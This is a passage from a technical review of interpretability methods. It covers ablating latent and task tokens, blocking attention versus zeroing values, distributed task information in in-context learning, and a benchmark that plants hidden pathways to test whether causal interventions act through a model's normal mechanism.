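Plain noise did far more harm than zeros in CoVT, but the reverse was true in Mirage. Matched noise did little harm in any of the three systems, which suggests presence dependence, as with the registers in the DINO models. The depth codes show content dependence, since random codes lowered accuracy by 20 points and correct codes raised it to 80.6%. Of the four, the depth codes are also the closest to a task identifier, which is also a token from a fixed vocabulary.

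The last row is less informative than it looks. Mull-Tokens puts 20 copies of one placeholder token in the prompt. If all the slots start with the same vector, copying the first slot's vector into the others changes nothing, much as averaging identifiers over a single task would.

### Tokens that get their content in later layers

Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Spatial-Thoughts*, argue that a small drop on this test does not show that a model ignores its tokens. They trained a model to answer questions about videos of rooms using "Space Tokens", which represent the shape of the scene and the objects in it. On VSI-Bench, a set of more than 5,000 such questions, the model scored 69.0 normally, 68.8 with zeros in the slots, 68.6 with plain noise and 68.7 with matched noise.

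The prompt contains a fixed sentence for each of six video frames, such as "Because the 3D feature of image 5 is", followed by eight copies of a placeholder token. The placeholder has the same embedding for every frame of every video, so it contains no information about any particular scene. The copies gain that information in later layers by attending to the images, and the surrounding words indicate which frame each copy belongs to. Overwriting the embedding removes only the marker of the token's type, and later layers can apparently recover the token's role from the rest of the sentence.

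This argument applies to some task identifiers, but not to one at the start of a text-generating model's input, because that token can't attend to any others. If the identifier follows an instruction such as "translate into Spanish", its position can pick up the task from those words. Overwriting its embedding might then have little effect, even if later tokens get the task from that position. In an encoder, the position can recover information from tokens on either side.

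### Blocking attention to the slot

Schofield and colleagues therefore left the embeddings alone and blocked attention to the Space Tokens while the model wrote its answer.

| VSI-Bench questions | Normal attention | Space Tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All eight types | 63.4 | 55.3 |
| Object size | 79.0 | 63.7 |
| Number of objects | 72.3 | 60.4 |
| Relative direction | 71.9 | 60.1 |
| Room size | 63.2 | 58.2 |
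| Order of appearance | 72.2 | 70.6 |
| Route planning | 30.9 | 32.0 |

The average fell by 8.1 points, compared with at most 0.4 in the replacement test. Schofield and colleagues conclude that the model needs the information in these tokens. This is plausible, particularly because the largest loss was on object size, which the tokens learned to represent. But they did not block an equal number of other tokens for comparison, so some of the drop may be a side effect of blocking any tokens.

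The normal score in this test is also 5.6 points lower than the original 69.0. The model's usual fast attention code doesn't accept custom masks, so the researchers switched to a slower version. They attribute the lower score to rounding differences. However, the room-size score fell from 76.7 to 63.2 while object size stayed at 79.0, which is more uneven than one would expect from rounding. Both columns of the table come from the slower code, so the comparison is still useful, but a baseline close to 69.0 would make it more convincing.

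*Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) describes a better-controlled experiment. It compares a model whose training forced visual information into its latent tokens with a control model that had the same extra tokens but was trained without that constraint. Removing the tokens at test time lowered the first model's accuracy from 83.6% to 76.2% and left the control at 79.5%. The researchers then blocked the models' direct access to the image, so that visual information could reach the answer only through the latent tokens. The first model still scored 70.5%, while the control scored 43.4%, about chance.

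### What happens to the remaining attention

Blocking sets the slot's attention score to minus infinity, which has the same effect as hidden padding: the slot's weight becomes zero and all the others grow by the same factor. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, include this rescaling in a formula that estimates how much each attention head's view of an image contributes to a word. In a single head, the formula for attention sinks gives the exact effect. If the slot has weight *a* and value vector *v*, and *m* is the weighted average of the other value vectors, blocking changes the output from *a v* + (1 − *a*) *m* to *m*:

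change = *a* (*m* − *v*)

The change therefore depends on the slot's weight and on how far its value is from the average of the others. *Value zeroing* instead keeps all the attention weights and sets only *v* to zero, so the output becomes (1 − *a*) *m*. The table compares the two methods for *a* = 0.6 and *m* = 1, using single numbers in place of vectors.

| What the slot contains | *v* | Normal output | Slot blocked | Value zeroed |
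|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing (an attention sink) | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| The same as the other tokens | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Information of its own | 3 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Blocking attention to a sink scales up the remaining weights and more than doubles the head's output, even though the sink contributed nothing to it. This can create a spurious dependence on the sink. Value zeroing leaves the head's output unchanged in this case, but it shrinks the output when a token merely duplicates others. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) reports that rescaling after tokens are removed can bring a layer's output closer to the original or move it further away. If blocking a task identifier lowers the score and value zeroing doesn't, the identifier was probably serving as a sink.

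In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) used both methods on a robot-control model that performs household tasks such as closing a fridge. The beginning-of-sequence token received a lot of attention and had a small value vector, as sinks usually do. But zeroing its value raised the robot's success rate by 13.2 percentage points in one run and 6.0 in another. A small value vector can therefore matter, probably because its contribution adds up over many heads and layers.

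Zheng and colleagues also found that two runs of the same unaltered policy disagreed on 7% to 11% of episodes, because the graphics processor doesn't add numbers in a fixed order. They therefore compared each intervention with a baseline from the same execution. The same precaution is sensible when ablating a task identifier if the expected effect is only a few points.

Blocking is more flexible than hidden padding, because the experimenter can limit it to certain layers, heads or connections. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocked one kind of connection at a time, in windows of four consecutive layers, and blocked other kinds in the same layers as a control. Using this method on a task identifier would show in which layers the model uses the slot. If blocking attention to the slot lowers the score in layers 1 to 4 but not in layers 9 to 12, the other tokens probably already carry the task information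 by layer 9.

*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) controls for the choice of heads. After blocking a connection in their selected heads, the researchers blocked the same connection in randomly chosen heads 100 times to see how large an effect arises by chance. They also blocked a similar connection from an irrelevant word.

### When the task is not in one place

Sometimes the task information is spread over so many positions that removing it from any one position has no effect. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, studied *in-context learning*, in which a model infers the task from examples in the prompt, without a task identifier. They tested Llama 3.2 3B on eight tasks, including writing a word in capitals, repeating it and giving its opposite. Each prompt contained five examples of a task, such as "cat" → "CAT", followed by a new word.

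From the fourth layer on, a simple classifier could identify the task with 100% accuracy from the activation at the last token of the examples. But that activation did not control which task the model performed. When Cheng and Zhang replaced it at any one of the 28 layers with the average activation from prompts for a different task, the model never switched to that task. Overwriting the activation at layer 14 with zeros or random values left the model's accuracy at 100%.

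The ablations at layer 14 are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the task information had probably moved out of the example tokens by then. When Cheng and Zhang replaced *all* the example tokens at layer 8, the model switched from repeating words to capitalising them in 96% of cases. At layer 14, the same replacement worked in only 18%. However, they also added noise to the last example token at every layer in turn, and accuracy still didn't fall. The other four examples were probably enough to show the task, since the model scored 85.4% with only two examples in the prompt.

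The successful transfer required replacing nearly all the positions. Replacing 10 of the roughly 19 tokens in the example answers switched the task in 10% of cases, and replacing all of them switched it in 90%. Most pairs of tasks did not transfer well even when all the tokens were replaced. Cheng and Zhang report an average of 16.7% over all 56 pairs, although their table of individual pairs averages 12.3%. Transfer worked best between tasks with similar output formats, so the activations may represent the form of the answer more than the task itself.

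Information from a task identifier spreads to other tokens, so overwriting only the identifier's position at layer 14 could leave the score at 100% even in a model that depends completely on being told its task. Overwriting the identifier at the input avoids this, but if the instruction also names the task, the experimenter has to remove that cue at the same time.

Cheng and Zhang also found that adding noise at the first token of the new word lowered accuracy by 53% to 100% in layers 0 to 14. They conclude that this position is necessary for the task. But the token is also part of the word that the model has to transform, so the noise destroyed the input along with any task information.

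### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Noise, like many other interventions, pushes activations off-distribution. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls such a shift harmless if it doesn't affect the computation being studied. A *pernicious* shift activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs, and so undermines conclusions about how the model normally works.

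For example, suppose a layer's normal activations are two-dimensional points (*x*, *y*) that all lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. An experimenter takes *x* from the activation (1, 0) and *y* from (0, 1), producing (1, 1). Both original activations are normal, but the combination is 1.41 from the origin, which is outside the normal range.

If the next layer uses only *x*, the shift is harmless, because (1, 1) gives the same result as (1, 0). But the next layer might also have a unit that outputs *x* + *y* − 1.5 when this is positive and 0 otherwise. Inside the circle, *x* + *y* is never more than 1.41, so the unit outputs 0. At (1, 1) it outputs 0.5. If that output favours the answer the experimenter expected, the intervention seems to confirm a mechanism that the model doesn't use.

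The same intervention can work through the normal mechanism on one input and a hidden pathway on another. In the paper's example, a tiny network sorts inputs into classes A and B. Adding the difference between the two class averages made the network classify both class B inputs as A. For one input, this activated a unit that class A inputs normally use, but for the other, it activated only a unit that no normal input had activated.

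A shift can also be harmless in one context and change the answer in another. In an extension of the same example, the altered network predicts class A when a separate context value is below 0.75 and class C when it is above. The unaltered network predicts class C only when the value exceeds 1. An experimenter who tested only low context values would not notice the change.

Whether a shift is harmful depends on the claim. If the claim is that the model normally gets its target language from the task slot, a hidden pathway would invalidate the result. The pathway doesn't matter if the claim is only that a vector in that slot can make the model translate into Dutch.

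### A benchmark with known hidden pathways

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* added hidden pathways to real networks, so that it was known which interventions depended on them. It ran 1,405,500 interventions across GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models chose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she".

1. The researchers added 24 units to a later layer. Each unit becomes active only when its input exceeds the highest value that occurs on any benchmark prompt, so the units are silent on all of these prompts and the model's answers stay the same.
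2. They altered an activation in an earlier layer, trying to change the answer, for example from "are" to "is".
3. They repeated the intervention with the added units switched off. If the answer had changed in step 2 but did not change now, they counted it as a *wrong-mechanism success*.

They then tested whether various scores could pick out the wrong-mechanism successes among all the successes. They measured this by the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Suppose two wrong-mechanism successes score 5 and 2, and two genuine ones score 3 and 1. The wrong-mechanism success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means genuine successes tend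 to score higher than wrong-mechanism ones.

Two of the scores measure how unnatural the altered activation is. *Nearest-neighbour distance* is its distance to the most similar normal activation, and *local-PCA distance* is its distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest normal activations.

The clamping test instead examines the feed-forward units in later layers. The researchers recorded each unit's normal range of values on prompts with the same answer. They then repeated the intervention while forcing every unit to stay within its range, and measured how much of the model's preference for the new answer disappeared. If most of it disappears, the answer depended on abnormal activity.

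The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models and both tasks. In three of the four types of planted pathway, individual units take values outside their normal ranges. In the other type, the pathway is spread over 128 units, each of which stays within its normal range, and only their combination is abnormal.

| Score | Single units leave their range | All units stay in range |
|---|---|---|
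| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local-PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping each unit | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after projection onto nearby normal activity | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The two distances were nearly useless. On the "he" or "she" task they scored below 0.5 in every model, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to look more natural than the genuine ones. The researchers suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, whereas the normal mechanism often needs a larger change.

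Clamping worked well when single units left their normal ranges, although the benchmark favours it here. In one type of pathway, clamping switches off the added units, which is nearly the same operation that defines a wrong-mechanism success. Clamping was unreliable on the harder test, pathways that stay in range. It scored 0.94 in GPT-2 on the "is" or "are" task, but between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. First projecting the activity onto nearby normal activity helped in most cases, but not on the "he" or "she" task in Qwen.

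The researchers also applied the clamping test to the original models, without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions depended strongly on units outside their normal ranges. This result is reassuring only about pathways that push units outside those ranges, because in models with planted pathways, the test caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when units left their ranges and at most 2.6% when they didn't.

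### Fitted vectors and task slots

Hidden pathways are a particular risk for vectors fitted by optimisation. The researchers trained interventions to change the answer in models with planted pathways. On the "he" or "she" task, when the pathways pushed single units out of range, between 81% and 100% of the successful interventions worked mostly through the planted units. In GPT-2, a penalty for abnormal activity in later layers cut this share from nearly 100% to below 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

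This result supports Li and Janson's warning that an optimised constant may activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use. In a task slot, such a constant could hide a real dependence on the task token. A similar penalty might reduce this risk, but this kind of penalty has been tested only on GPT-2 and only for interventions that change the answer.

How natural a replacement vector looks therefore does not prove whether the effect is genuine or spurious. Zeros are unnatural in the [CLS] slot of the DINO models, but replacing [CLS] with its average lowered classification performance just as much as zeroing it did.

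The benchmark covers only interventions that produced an expected answer, not drops in performance. This makes it most relevant to swaps between task identifiers, where the expected answer is the donor task's output. Deletion and zeroing usually have no expected answer, so the AUROCs don't show how well clamping would separate a genuine drop from a spurious one.

An experimenter could still clamp later units to their normal ranges after removing an identifier. If the score recovered, abnormal activity probably caused part of the drop. If it didn't, the cause would remain uncertain, because the test clamps only feed-forward units at the final position. It would miss damage in the attention layers or at other positions, as well as abnormal combinations of individually normal values.
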